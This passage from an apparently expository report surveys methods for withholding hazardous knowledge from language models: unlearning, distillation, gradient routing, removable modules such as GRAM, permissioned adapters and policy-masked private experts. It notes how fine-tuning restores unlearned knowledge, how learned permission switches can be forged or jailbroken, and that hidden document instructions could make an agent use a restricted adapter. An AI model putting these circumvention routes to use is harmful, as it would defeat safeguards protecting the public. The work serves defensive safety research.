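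In tests with 100-million-parameter models, the distilled copies relearned Korean or multiplication far more slowly than the unlearned originals. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The result depends on how well the initial unlearning worked, though. RMU had removed arithmetic poorly, and its distilled copy resisted relearning less well.

Training from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old weights only partly:

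θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N,

where N is random noise, β scales it and α sets how much of the old model to discard. They then repair the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, this matched the resistance of retraining on filtered data for 60% to 80% of the compute, with labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. That is a real saving for a company with a finished model, and a company that already distils its models to make them cheaper to run could add unlearning beforehand at little extra cost.

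The method also made unlearning of WMDP's hazardous knowledge more durable. But the most detailed results come from tiny models and from skills that are easy to tell apart, such as English and Korean. Virology and pharmacology may be harder to separate.

### Sealing the path to relearning

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues set the harder goal of making a model resist learning a subject, even one it never knew. They took a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that had never seen 20 of the TOFU authors, applied unlearning with 80 facts about those authors, then fine-tuned it on 160 different facts. Fine-tuning raised a score for how readily the model reproduced the 160 facts from 0.112 to 0.326 when the unlearning method was NPO, and from 0.032 to 0.257 when it was RMU.

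One unlearning method uses the MLP block's activation function f, which is almost flat for sufficiently negative inputs. Where f is flat, its gradient is close to zero, so fine-tuning hardly changes the weights that feed into it. The method first trains a throwaway copy of the model on forbidden text to find the channels that respond most. It then returns to the original weights and trains the model to push those channels into the flat region, suppress forbidden answers and preserve normal ones.

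In a preliminary test, stopping the most responsive 10% of channels in each layer from learning cut the gain from fine-tuning by 24%. The full method resisted fine-tuning better than ordinary unlearning on both TOFU and WMDP, in several families of models. However, under the paper's definition, an attack succeeds only if the model stays generally useful, and someone who wants one dangerous skill may not care about the model's other abilities. A person with the weights could also edit the sealed channels directly.

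### Hosted models and downloaded ones

Unlearning is a useful extra layer of protection for a model on a company's own servers. If a customer finds a wording that the classifier misjudges, the model is less likely to give a correct answer. Circuit breaking also kept working when O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant document in the prompt, but filtering did not. The study by Gupta and colleagues suggests that a persistent user can still get a good deal of information out of the model, so a company shouldn't rely on unlearning alone.

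Unlearning works better for stopping a model from copying text, as a publisher might demand, than for removing the information in it. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) tested methods on news articles. Its own method reduced word-for-word copying to the level of a model retrained without the articles, while keeping 91% of the model's usefulness. No method reduced the model's ability to answer questions about the articles to the retrained model's level while keeping more than two-thirds of its usefulness.

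A company that controls the servers can suppress a model's knowledge without changing its weights. *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's internal state as it reads each prompt. This steers it towards "I don't know" on questions about what it should forget and has almost no effect on questions about what it should keep. The adjustment is easy to reverse, which helps with scoping because the pharmacy and a vaccine laboratory could use the same weights with different adjustments.

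The pharmacy could also undo unlearning by accident. The findings of Yoon and colleagues suggest that some of the withheld knowledge may return if the pharmacy fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own customers' questions and these resemble the forget set in form. The developer should therefore test the model again after the last round of fine-tuning.

Ordinary unlearning does little more than briefly delay someone who has the model's weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that existing tests can't certify that a model will resist a determined attacker with that access. Distillation is the most promising fix because it discards the old weights, but it needs testing on large models and closely related subjects. If a developer has not yet trained the model, filtering the training data is safer, especially by token, which Rathi and Radford found much harder to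 undo than RMU.

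## Removable modules built during pretraining

Filtering the training data keeps virology out of a model's weights, but the developer has to train a separate model for each set of topics to exclude. Unlearning avoids this by modifying a finished model, but a little fine-tuning can often bring the knowledge back. To get the benefits of both, several research groups have tried training one model on all the data while concentrating its knowledge of virology in a small group of weights. The developer can then delete those weights from a pharmacy's copy and keep them in a vaccine laboratory's. Ordinary training spreads this knowledge through the whole network, so these groups have to change how the model learns.

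### Blocking part of the learning signal

Training works out its gradients backwards. It measures the error in a prediction and passes an error signal back from the last layer to the first, and each weight moves according to the signal that reaches it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block this signal at chosen points, depending on the text. Let v be a part of the network, such as a neuron, and let u be any part that takes v's output as input. Then

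signal at v = Σᵤ α(v→u) · (signal at u) · ∂u/∂v.

In ordinary training, every α is 1. In gradient routing, the developer sets some to 0 for text about viruses, so that in the chosen layers only the neurons reserved for virology learn from that text. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, is unchanged and still uses every neuron.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows the effect. When asked about a virus, it outputs a + b, and the correct output is 1. Both weights start at 0, and each training step moves them in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − a − b. Ordinary training moves both equally until each is 0.5, so deleting b still leaves an output of 0.5. If the developer blocks updates to a, only b changes, rising to 1, and deleting it returns the output to 0.

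Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. They added extra neurons to some layers and directed the training updates from words in the forest stories to those neurons. After training, they deleted the neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage. When every forest story had a label, filtering those stories out of the training data produced the model that was hardest to retrain on them. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than filtering did. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

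They also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing only 20 words and word pieces, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", into 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by even more, 1.94, on general web text. A short fine-tuning run on general text repaired most of the damage to general text. After 20 further training steps on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology but only 0.03 higher on general text. The chosen neurons held some of the model's virology knowledge, but the model plainly used them for much else. Training on two documents is also a very mild test of whether the deleted knowledge can be recovered.

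### Masking weights instead of signals

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) attributes part of the problem to gradient routing blocking gradients at the neurons between an MLP's two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂. Virology text then can't update W₁ through the blocked neurons, but it still updates W₂, because gradients reach W₂ before they reach those neurons. Earlier layers also lose the gradients they would have received through those neurons, which distorts learning elsewhere.

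Selective gradient masking (SGTM) reserves some MLP neurons and attention weights in every layer. For text on the withheld subject, it computes all the gradients normally and then sets them to zero for every weight outside the reserved group. On text labelled as general, it sets the reserved weights to zero during the forward pass, so the rest of the model has to learn to work without them.

Shilov and colleagues used SGTM to train a 254-million-parameter model on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any level of general knowledge, the SGTM model was worse at biology than both filtered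 models. It kept some knowledge of chemistry and medicine that the stricter filter removed, and it learned less biology from articles on those subjects than the model with the weaker filter did. It also learned more slowly, which was equivalent to wasting about 5% of the training compute.

Models trained with SGTM also resisted relearning biology during fine-tuning as well as models trained on filtered data did. The team fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on all the data.

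| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering, biology only | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering, biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

The training set contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, and restoring the model's knowledge of the subject took about two-thirds as much text, which is close to teaching it biology from scratch. Anyone with the text and the weights can still do this. Shilov and colleagues also expect their models, like models trained on filtered data, to use dangerous documents that someone puts in the prompt.

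### Why missing labels do less damage

A developer with labels good enough to route virology text could use the same labels to filter it out. The case for routing therefore depends heavily on what happens to text that the labels miss.

In the toy model, suppose half of the virology passages have no label. A labelled passage moves only b, while an unlabelled one moves a and b equally. So b moves twice as fast as a, and training ends with a at 1/3 and b at 2/3. Deleting b removes two-thirds of the answer. A filter would discard the labelled passages, but the model would eventually learn the whole answer from the unlabelled ones, and there would be no separate weight to delete.

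Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption and propose that it happens in three steps. Labelled text creates features in the reserved neurons that are useful for the wider subject. Those features then help predict related unlabelled text, which reduces the error. The rest of the network then has less error to learn from, so it doesn't develop the same features. In one test, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in the list of numbers passed between layers. Other words, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", came to align with that position.

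Shilov and colleagues measured how much gets past this mechanism by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove and some of the Spanish left unlabelled. In one run, the remaining weights learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, which is a leak of 0.7%. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Unlabelled Spanish also changed the reserved weights, relative to their size, far more than English did, which supports the proposed mechanism. Spanish is unusually easy to tell from English, though, and I expect pathogen research to leak more into the rest of biology.

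### A core and four modules

The most developed version is GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026. It is designed for several subjects at once. Each layer has a large core MLP block and one small module per restricted subject, and the layer computes

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the core, E₂ onwards are the modules, and each m is a switch set to 0 or 1. The core's switch is always 1. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, in that order, the pharmacy would get the settings (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and a vaccine laboratory (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Roland and colleagues call such a selection a capability profile. All the weights that the modules share, including attention, count as part of the core.

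| Method | Text labelled virology | General text | Unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Everything is active. In chosen layers, only the added neurons learn. | Everything is active and learns. | Same as general text |
| SGTM | Everything is active. Only the reserved weights learn. | The reserved weights are set to 0. The rest learn. | Everything is active and learns. |
| GRAM | The core and the virology module are active. The module always learns, and the core learns with probability p_as. | The core is active, and with probability p_cr so is one random module. Whatever is active learns. | Everything is active and learns. |

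The two probabilities are meant to address problems that Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found with strict masking in *Memorization Sinks*. They wanted to confine repeated passages, which models tend to memorise, to particular neurons. When only those neurons could learn from the repeated passages, the model became worse at language in general, because the shared neurons missed good training text. Deleting those neurons made it worse still, because the two groups had adapted to each other during training, even though they had learned from different text.

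In GRAM, p_as controls how much the core learns from restricted text. Raising it improves the model but separates the restricted knowledge less well. On a small model trained on stories, raising p_as from 0 to 1 increased the core's compute ratio (where 1 matches a model trained normally on everything) from 0.90 to 0.97, and the ratio for subjects with their module switched on from 0.88 to 1.04. But the ratio for subjects with their module switched off also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89 before fine-tuning and from 0.78 to 0.97 after it, so deleting a module achieves very little when p_as is 1.

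The other probability, p_cr, trains the core to work both with and without modules. With p_cr at 0, the core scored 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module switched on, because the modules had never been trained on general text and interfered with the core's handling of it. Between 0.4 and 0.8, both scores were about 0.93. At 1, a module was always present in training, and the core came to depend on it, scoring only 0.79 alone. Roland and colleagues recommend 0.3 to 0.5 for p_as and 0.2 to 0.5 for p_cr.

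### Aliens, deadlines and children's stories

The first full test used two million short stories on 48 topics. The model had 26 million parameters and had modules for four of the topics, including alien encounters and deadlines. The comparison methods were filtering with five separate runs, MaxEnt unlearning, LoRA adapters added to a model trained on only the other 44 topics, and DEMix. DEMix is an older design in which each subject has its own full-sized block and no core is shared. The figures are compute ratios, averaged over profiles that keep one restricted topic or none.

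| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics withheld | Withheld, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM's scores were within 0.02 of filtering's in every column, and it needed one training run instead of five. MaxEnt withheld very little to begin with, and fine-tuning restored nearly all of what it had withheld. DEMix had the lowest scores on withheld topics only because it learned every topic badly. Among the other methods, the adapters withheld the most, but the model with adapters was also weaker on general stories, which probably explains some of the difference.

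One test prompt has a boy called Samuel waking to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, the model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. When the module was turned off, Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields instead. The story still made sense, with the robots explaining the sound.

The separation still worked when the number of restricted topics increased from 4 to 20, although withheld topics became slightly easier to recover. The modules split a fixed share of the training text, so each had less to learn from with 20 topics.

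### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

A more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters. Its core learned from 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Each of the four modules learned from about 40 million tokens on one subject: virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers, or code in Lisp, a rare programming language. The Lisp code stood in for a company's private software. The core's scientific papers went through the same processing as the modules' papers, so a module couldn't look useful just by learning the format of scientific papers.

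GRAM again roughly matched filtering on general text, kept subjects and withheld subjects, as did LoRA adapters with the same number of weights as the modules. With its module on, GRAM's ratio for virology was about 0.98, compared with 0.95 for the adapter. Roland and colleagues point out that adapters are well suited to a small amount of specialised text seen only once, and might do worse with more. In another test, they built GRAM's modules as adapters and got much the same results, so the training rules matter more than the shape of the module.

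The half a million tokens used in the fine-tuning test were 1.3% of the full model's training data on each withheld subject, and the team trained on them for up to 200 passes. Fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect, while GRAM, the adapters and filtering all resisted much better. This is good evidence of resistance only to attacks that use little data. The Wikipedia models in Shilov and colleagues' test recovered completely after training on enough biology text, whether they had been built with filtering or SGTM.

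Roland and colleagues also looked at which words became harder to predict when a module was turned off. In the sentences they chose, these were specialist terms such as "fission" and "viral", while grammar was unaffected. This suggests the module holds knowledge of the subject. But like all of GRAM's scores, the result is based on loss, so it doesn't measure how useful the model's advice would be.

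The test also doesn't show that GRAM can separate dangerous virology from useful virology. Its labels came from whole collections of papers, so the virology module contains both kinds, and a profile must include or omit both. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible where competences overlap heavily. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) studies that overlap by comparing six models trained with SGTM for between 0% and 100% of their steps. The models that used SGTM for more of their training had less entanglement between the withheld subject and the rest of their knowledge. Unlearning caused more collateral damage in the models with greater entanglement. Routing during part of training may therefore help a developer who intends to unlearn a subject later.

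### When half of the labels are missing

Roland and colleagues then removed the labels from half of the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and the adapters treated unlabelled text as general, while GRAM switched on every module and trained the whole model on it. After all the modules were deleted, GRAM's ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96, slightly below the 0.99 of the other two methods.

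This is GRAM's clearest advantage, since nobody has perfect labels for trillions of words. Absorption would explain it. But the researchers removed labels at random, so every kind of virology passage that lacked a label also appeared with one. A real classifier makes systematic mistakes. For example, it might miss nearly every passage about animal viruses in farming reports, and a module that has never learned from such passages may not absorb them. Roland and colleagues list label errors of this kind among the open questions in their account for general readers.

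### Several modules at once, or half of one

A hospital might need a model that knows both virology and nuclear physics. GRAM scored the same on virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, although training had never used more than one module at a time. Adding all four LoRA adapters together made the model worse in every subject. Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM does better. If the result holds for every combination, one training run with four modules would replace the 16 separate models that filtering would need.

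A module can also run at partial strength, with its output multiplied by a number t between 0 and 1. Raising t from 0 to 1 moved the subject's ratio smoothly from its withheld level to about 1 and left general performance unchanged. Running a module at partial strength only loosely resembles attenuation, the passing on of a weaker right. An attenuated right, such as read-only access to a file, rules out a definite set of actions. Running a virology module at half strength makes the model worse at predicting every kind of virology text, including harmless text, and no one can list what that rules out.

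### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

GRAM gave similar results to data filtering at all seven model sizes that Roland and colleagues tested. With both methods, larger models fell further behind normally trained models of the same size on the withheld subjects. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model learns mostly grammar and other things that every subject shares, while a larger one learns more that is specific to virology and can't be learned from other text. Larger models were still better at the withheld subjects than smaller ones, and a larger model with its virology module deleted can do better on virology than a smaller model with nothing removed.

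Anthropic also reports that getting round the protection became relatively harder and took more resources as models got larger. At least some of this effect comes from the design of the test, which gave the attacker half a million tokens per subject at every model size, while the training data grew with the model. Those tokens equalled about 22% of the smallest model's training data on each restricted subject, but only about 0.2% of the largest model's. Roland and colleagues say that they expected the effect for this reason. The trend might be much flatter if the attacker's data also grew with the model.

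At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better than expected on the subject it kept, but the team had also changed how it combined gradients from different batches. Before the change, gradients from general text had diluted what the modules learned. In a comparison at 200 million parameters, the new procedure raised GRAM's ratio for kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left withheld subjects almost unchanged. So the smaller GRAM models were probably a little worse than they needed to be. The team ran the two largest sizes only once each.

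### Separate neurons for six million articles

Four modules are manageable, but a module for every publisher or every article would make a model enormous. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) avoids this with models called NULLs, in which sources share neurons in different combinations. Each layer in the paper's Wikipedia model has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. A random number generator seeded with each article's title picks 100 sinks for that article, so the same title always gives the same 100.

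NULLs don't block gradients, so an article trains both the shared neurons and its own sinks. Later articles partly overwrite what the shared neurons learned from it, but very few of them update the same sinks. A fact found in one article therefore stays in that article's sinks, while a fact repeated across many articles builds up in the shared neurons. In the earlier work on memorisation, Ghosal and colleagues had used the same process to close more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen passages, in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

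The Wikipedia model had a billion parameters and treated each of about six million articles as a separate source. To switch off an article, the researchers activated the sinks of the most similar one. The model then lost most of the facts that only the switched-off article contained and kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without that article. NPO and gradient ascent made the model lose both kinds of fact at about the same rate. The model averaged 56.0% on four general tests, compared with 55.5% for a standard model of the same size.

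That selectivity suits a publisher who wants one article removed. It suits the pharmacy much less, because thousands of articles repeat the basics of virology, which would end up in the shared neurons. To withhold a subject, the developer has to define it as a single source before training. Ghosal and colleagues trained a second model with the seven Harry Potter books defined as one source. With the books' sinks turned off, the model relearned the text no faster than one that had never seen it, whereas fine-tuning reversed NPO's unlearning within ten steps. Handling requests that don't match a source defined in advance remains an open problem.

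Deleting the sinks permanently, as an open-weight release would require, is harder than leaving them switched off. About 1.25% of the articles, or some 75,000, share each sink. If one article's sinks were deleted, every other article would lose about one of its 100 sinks. But deleting the sinks for 55 articles would remove about half of the pool, and with it half of what the model had stored about everything else. The experiments only switched sinks off, so they didn't test deletion.

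### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

All of these methods require a developer to start pretraining again. None of the teams tested their method with instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Instruction tuning changes the whole model and could spread restricted knowledge back into the core. When the work came out, Anthropic had not used GRAM in any production model or tried it at the scale of its largest models.

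Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, take on both problems. Their method, REX, from October 2026, starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each piece of text:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the K experts that the router scores highest,

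where g is the weight the router gives each one. In GRAM the operator sets the switches for a whole deployment, while here the model chooses experts as it reads.

REX first finds the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text activates most, relative to general text. It copies them and weakens the originals. Further training on hazardous text then changes only the copies and the router. On general text, the router can't select the copies, so the original experts process it without them and gradually lose hazardous knowledge that training no longer reinforces. Two added penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them. Finally, the developer deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU unlearning to the remaining model.

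Jin and colleagues tested three models with at least 26 billion parameters each, and measured performance with questions instead of loss. These are their results for Qwen3.5 (35 billion parameters) on MMLU and the biology part of WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded the life sciences.

| Version of the model | WMDP biology | MMLU |
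|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| RMU only, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| Copies deleted, RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Copies deleted, RMU, copies put back, fine-tuned, copies deleted again | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Deleting the copies removed only about a third of the original model's margin over guessing, but restoring them to the cleaned model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. The copies and the rest of the model had each held much of the knowledge, so REX had duplicated it more than moved it, and RMU did a large share of the removal.

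The copies were more useful during instruction tuning. With them in place, the router sent biology-related text to them, and deleting them removed much of what the model had relearned. This is encouraging for GRAM, whose modules could also stay in place during instruction tuning, though nobody has reported trying it.

The 42.8% figure describes the model as released. Someone who downloads and fine-tunes it doesn't have the copies, so the 63.0% figure, which came from fine-tuning on harmless instructions, is a better guide to the result. Jin and colleagues didn't report an attack that fine-tuned the released model on biology.

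Most of the damage to other knowledge was in related subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in score after hazardous biology was removed. On Intern-S2, another of the three models, accuracy on these subjects was 68.2% after REX and 85.8% after RMU alone. That loss would matter to a pharmacy using the model, since its customers mostly ask about health.

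## Adapters, experts and internal limits switched by permission

A hospital might want one assistant for all its staff, even though cardiologists are allowed to read patients' records and finance officers are not. If it fine-tunes a single model on everything it holds, anyone who uses the model can draw on patients' records. Pretraining a new model with removable modules costs far more than most hospitals could pay. It is cheaper to leave a finished model's weights unchanged and put what each group is allowed to know into separate parts. The server then switches on each part only for people with permission to use it.

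### One adapter for each access group

Fleshman and Van Durme use a hospital like this as their example in *AdapterSwap*. They sort documents by who may read them and train one LoRA adapter on each group, using the same fixed base model. They also fit a small program, the retriever, which learns what kind of text each adapter covers. Suppose someone asks how much the average cardiac visit costs. The retriever ranks the adapters by how well they match the question, and the system rules out those the person may not use and applies the best of the rest. The cardiologist therefore gets an answer based on what patients paid, while the finance officer gets one based on payroll and supplies.

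The experiments used four base models of about 7 billion parameters, with 21 websites standing in for access groups. Each adapter was trained for ten passes over its own website's pages. In the test, the model was given the first half of a page, and its perplexity was measured on the second half. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces of text.

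| Base model | All adapters available | Right adapter withheld | Best two adapters averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama 2 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

Withholding the right adapter made a large difference, but probably a smaller one than the second column shows. A person without access got the next-best adapter, which was trained on a different website and may have been worse than no adapter. Fleshman and Van Durme's tables don't include results for the base model alone, so readers can't check this.

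The design also makes data easier to delete. If a patient withdraws their records, the hospital retrains one adapter without them. Fleshman and Van Durme found that this could be up to 80 times more efficient than fine-tuning again on the whole collection.

These rights belong to the person and cover every task, as with vetted accounts at AI companies. Hidden instructions in a document could therefore make a cardiologist's agent use the patient adapter. Because a server chooses adapters separately for each request, it could load one for a single task, but it would need a way to identify the task.

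### Auditing the switch

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) defines correct access control for such systems and gives a way to test it. In the paper, a security domain is a set of records that require the same credentials. The server checks a user's credentials and uses a list that the user can't see or change to look up which domains they may use. Access control is correct if every answer comes only from the adapters for those domains and the weights that all users share. This definition restricts which weights run but doesn't limit what the answer contains.

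To check a running system, an auditor sends it the same question as two different users. For example, the auditor asks a cardiology question first as a user entitled to the cardiology domain, then as one entitled only to finance. The access advantage is the difference in how well the two answers reflect the cardiology data, and the system passes if this difference exceeds a chosen threshold.

Jayaraman and colleagues measure the difference in two ways. Their utility gap index is the plainer one:

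utility gap = | score with the right adapter − score with another domain's adapter |,

averaged over pairs of domains. The domain distinguishability index uses membership inference, a technique for guessing whether a model trained on a given text, mostly from how confidently it predicts that text. With the cardiology adapter on, the auditor runs this on cardiology texts and finance texts. One version of the index is the chance that a random cardiology text gets a higher score than a random finance text, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

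With one domain per user, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.93 and 1.00 on this version across four datasets, while the utility gap was at most about 0.50. Jayaraman and colleagues prefer distinguishability because it still shows which adapter is running when the answers hardly differ.

That makes it a good test for setup errors, such as a server that loads the wrong adapter. But both measures compare one adapter with another, so neither shows how much a user can get with no adapter. Suppose the base model answers 60% of virology questions correctly and the virology adapter raises this to 90%. If other adapters leave the base model's score unchanged, the gap is 0.30, which would pass comfortably, even though users without permission still get correct answers to 60% of the questions.

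### When a user has rights to several domains

A hospital's research director may need access to the cardiology, oncology and finance adapters at once. The simplest approach is to run all the permitted adapters and average their outputs. The server can also merge the adapters' weights into one beforehand, or the hospital can train a new adapter on the combined data. Jayaraman and colleagues tried all three methods. The table gives the utility gap in exact-match accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B when users have access to two domains.

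| Dataset | Outputs averaged | Weights merged | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

A smaller gap here mostly means that the entitled user gets worse answers, because the adapters interfere with each other. Beyond two domains, averaging the adapters' outputs worked very badly, while performance fell more slowly when their weights were merged. Training an adapter on the combined data kept working, but it requires a separate adapter for every combination of domains that some user has permission to use. Ten domains allow 1,023 combinations, though a real organisation would use far fewer. AdapterSwap also had trouble combining adapters. Its best two included the right one for 82% to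 88% of pages, but averaging them was still about as bad as withholding the right adapter, or worse.

A common explanation for interference between two adapters is that they change the weights in overlapping directions. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, tested this with adapters that store the direction of a change separately from its size. If overlap were the main problem, a merge that averaged the directions properly should have beaten plain averaging. On SimpleQA, with two domains, both methods scored 0.53% with Llama and about 1.2% with Mistral. They conclude that the geometry of the weights doesn't explain interference. This is weak evidence, because both methods got so few answers right that they had almost no room to differ.

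Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also interpret distinguishability in the opposite way from Jayaraman and colleagues. They count any score above 0.5 as a weakness, because it lets someone detect which data a model trained on, and their merged adapters scored about 0.61. Both interpretations are reasonable, since a hospital wants the cardiology adapter to have learned its records but may not want an entitled user to confirm that a particular patient's file was among them. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues accordingly say their system doesn't provide strict isolation.

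Other designs try to avoid merging weights. *AC-LoRA* picks adapters by permission and by similarity to the question, then merges their responses in proportion to that similarity. On two datasets, it reportedly performed at least as well as leading methods for mixing adapters. *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs*, by Grimes, Kuo and colleagues, confines what the model learns from each document to a small set of parameters. The server can include or leave out each set for each query, even when it processes several queries together. The unlearning test used the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, so it is unclear how well the method works for a broad skill.

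### An absent adapter withholds only what the base never learned

Companies mostly want permissioned adapters for confidential data. For instance, *Secure LLM inference*, a post on IBM's developer site by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, proposes LoRA adapters with role-based routing to keep staff from seeing confidential company information. This is the easy case because a public base model wasn't trained on the company's confidential data, so it can't reveal that data from its weights without the adapter.

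Virology is different, because the base model already learned about it in pretraining. The results from Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues give some idea of how little an adapter controls in that case. Unlike Jayaraman and colleagues, they measured how much an adapter improved on the model without it, and the gain on WMDP was between 11 and 12 percentage points. Someone denied the adapter loses that gain but still has everything the base model learned, so an attacker with a good jailbreak would lose little.

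Adapters can be used to withhold a public subject only if the base model lacks it, so Roland and colleagues started their LoRA comparison from a base model trained without the restricted topics. A developer could likewise filter virology out of the pretraining data once and offer vetted laboratories an adapter trained on it, while storing only one full model.

### A switch on the server and a switch in the model

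A prompt can't make a model use an adapter that the server hasn't loaded. Other systems keep everything in one set of weights and train the model to follow each user's permissions. Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues' *sudoLLM* subtly changes each query depending on the user, and trains the model to give sensitive information only when those changes mark the user as authorised. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) labels the information in a request with the access it requires and trains the model to reason about authorisation as part of producing its answer. Lee and colleagues' special marker, which unlocks hazardous answers, is a similar switch.

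A user can attack a learned switch by forging the signal, either by typing the marker or by imitating the pattern. The server can prevent much of this by stripping such text from the user's input. A user can also try to get the model to answer without the signal, as in an ordinary jailbreak. The server can't rule this out the way it can deny access to a file, because a learned switch, like a refusal, relies on the model's training alone to keep restricted knowledge out of the answer.

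A single model can, however, follow rules too fine-grained for separate adapters, such as letting a nurse see one patient's allergies but not their psychiatric history. It also avoids the need to merge adapters when a user has several roles. This approach may be enough for a company's own staff, who could lose their jobs for getting around the rules, but it adds little to existing safety training when the aim is to withhold dangerous skills from strangers.

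### Private experts

*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, August 2026) puts a server-controlled switch inside a mixture-of-experts model, where a router normally picks a few small MLP blocks, called experts, for each token. Huang and Singh froze all the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B and added 16 private experts to each of two layers. They trained only these experts and their router, on about 16 million tokens of tool-use examples.

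For each request, the server sets a permission, and the layer adds a mask to the router's scores before it chooses:

masked score = router score + (0 if the request may use this expert, −∞ if not).

Suppose the layer uses two experts at a time. Public experts A and B score 2.0 and 1.2, and private experts C and D score 3.5 and 0.4. With no mask, the layer would use C and A. For a denied request, the mask sets the scores of C and D to −∞, so the layer uses A and B. For an allowed request, the mask excludes A and B instead, so the layer uses C and D. A missing or malformed permission counts as a denial.

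Huang and Singh ran the same tasks under four conditions: the original model, then the extended model with access allowed, denied, and allowed again, which they call recovery. The answers in recovery were identical to those given when access was first allowed. In a separate stress test of 64 scenarios, the server denied 96 requests, and no private expert ran for any of them. In another check, readings from sensors attached directly to the experts matched the system's own logs.

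In some of these scenarios, the user told the model to ignore the denial, posed as the system, or named the private experts. These prompts failed, as expected, because the mask does not depend on the prompt. The more useful scenarios tested for engineering mistakes. In one group, the server processed allowed and denied requests together, and in another, it made the stored intermediate results of an allowed request available to a denied one. Real services constantly process requests together and reuse stored results to save time, and either practice could leak what the private experts had computed. The system kept the mixed requests apart and rejected the stored results.

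For comparison, Huang and Singh trained a LoRA adapter on the same data, with almost exactly as many weights. They later gave the adapter its own switch.

| Condition | Tool calls similar to the training data | Unfamiliar tasks that need a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| Private experts, allowed | 61.0% | 72.0% |
| Private experts, denied | 56.0% | 54.7% |
| Adapter, always on | 55.0% | 70.7% |
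| Adapter with a switch, allowed | 54.0% | 72.0% |
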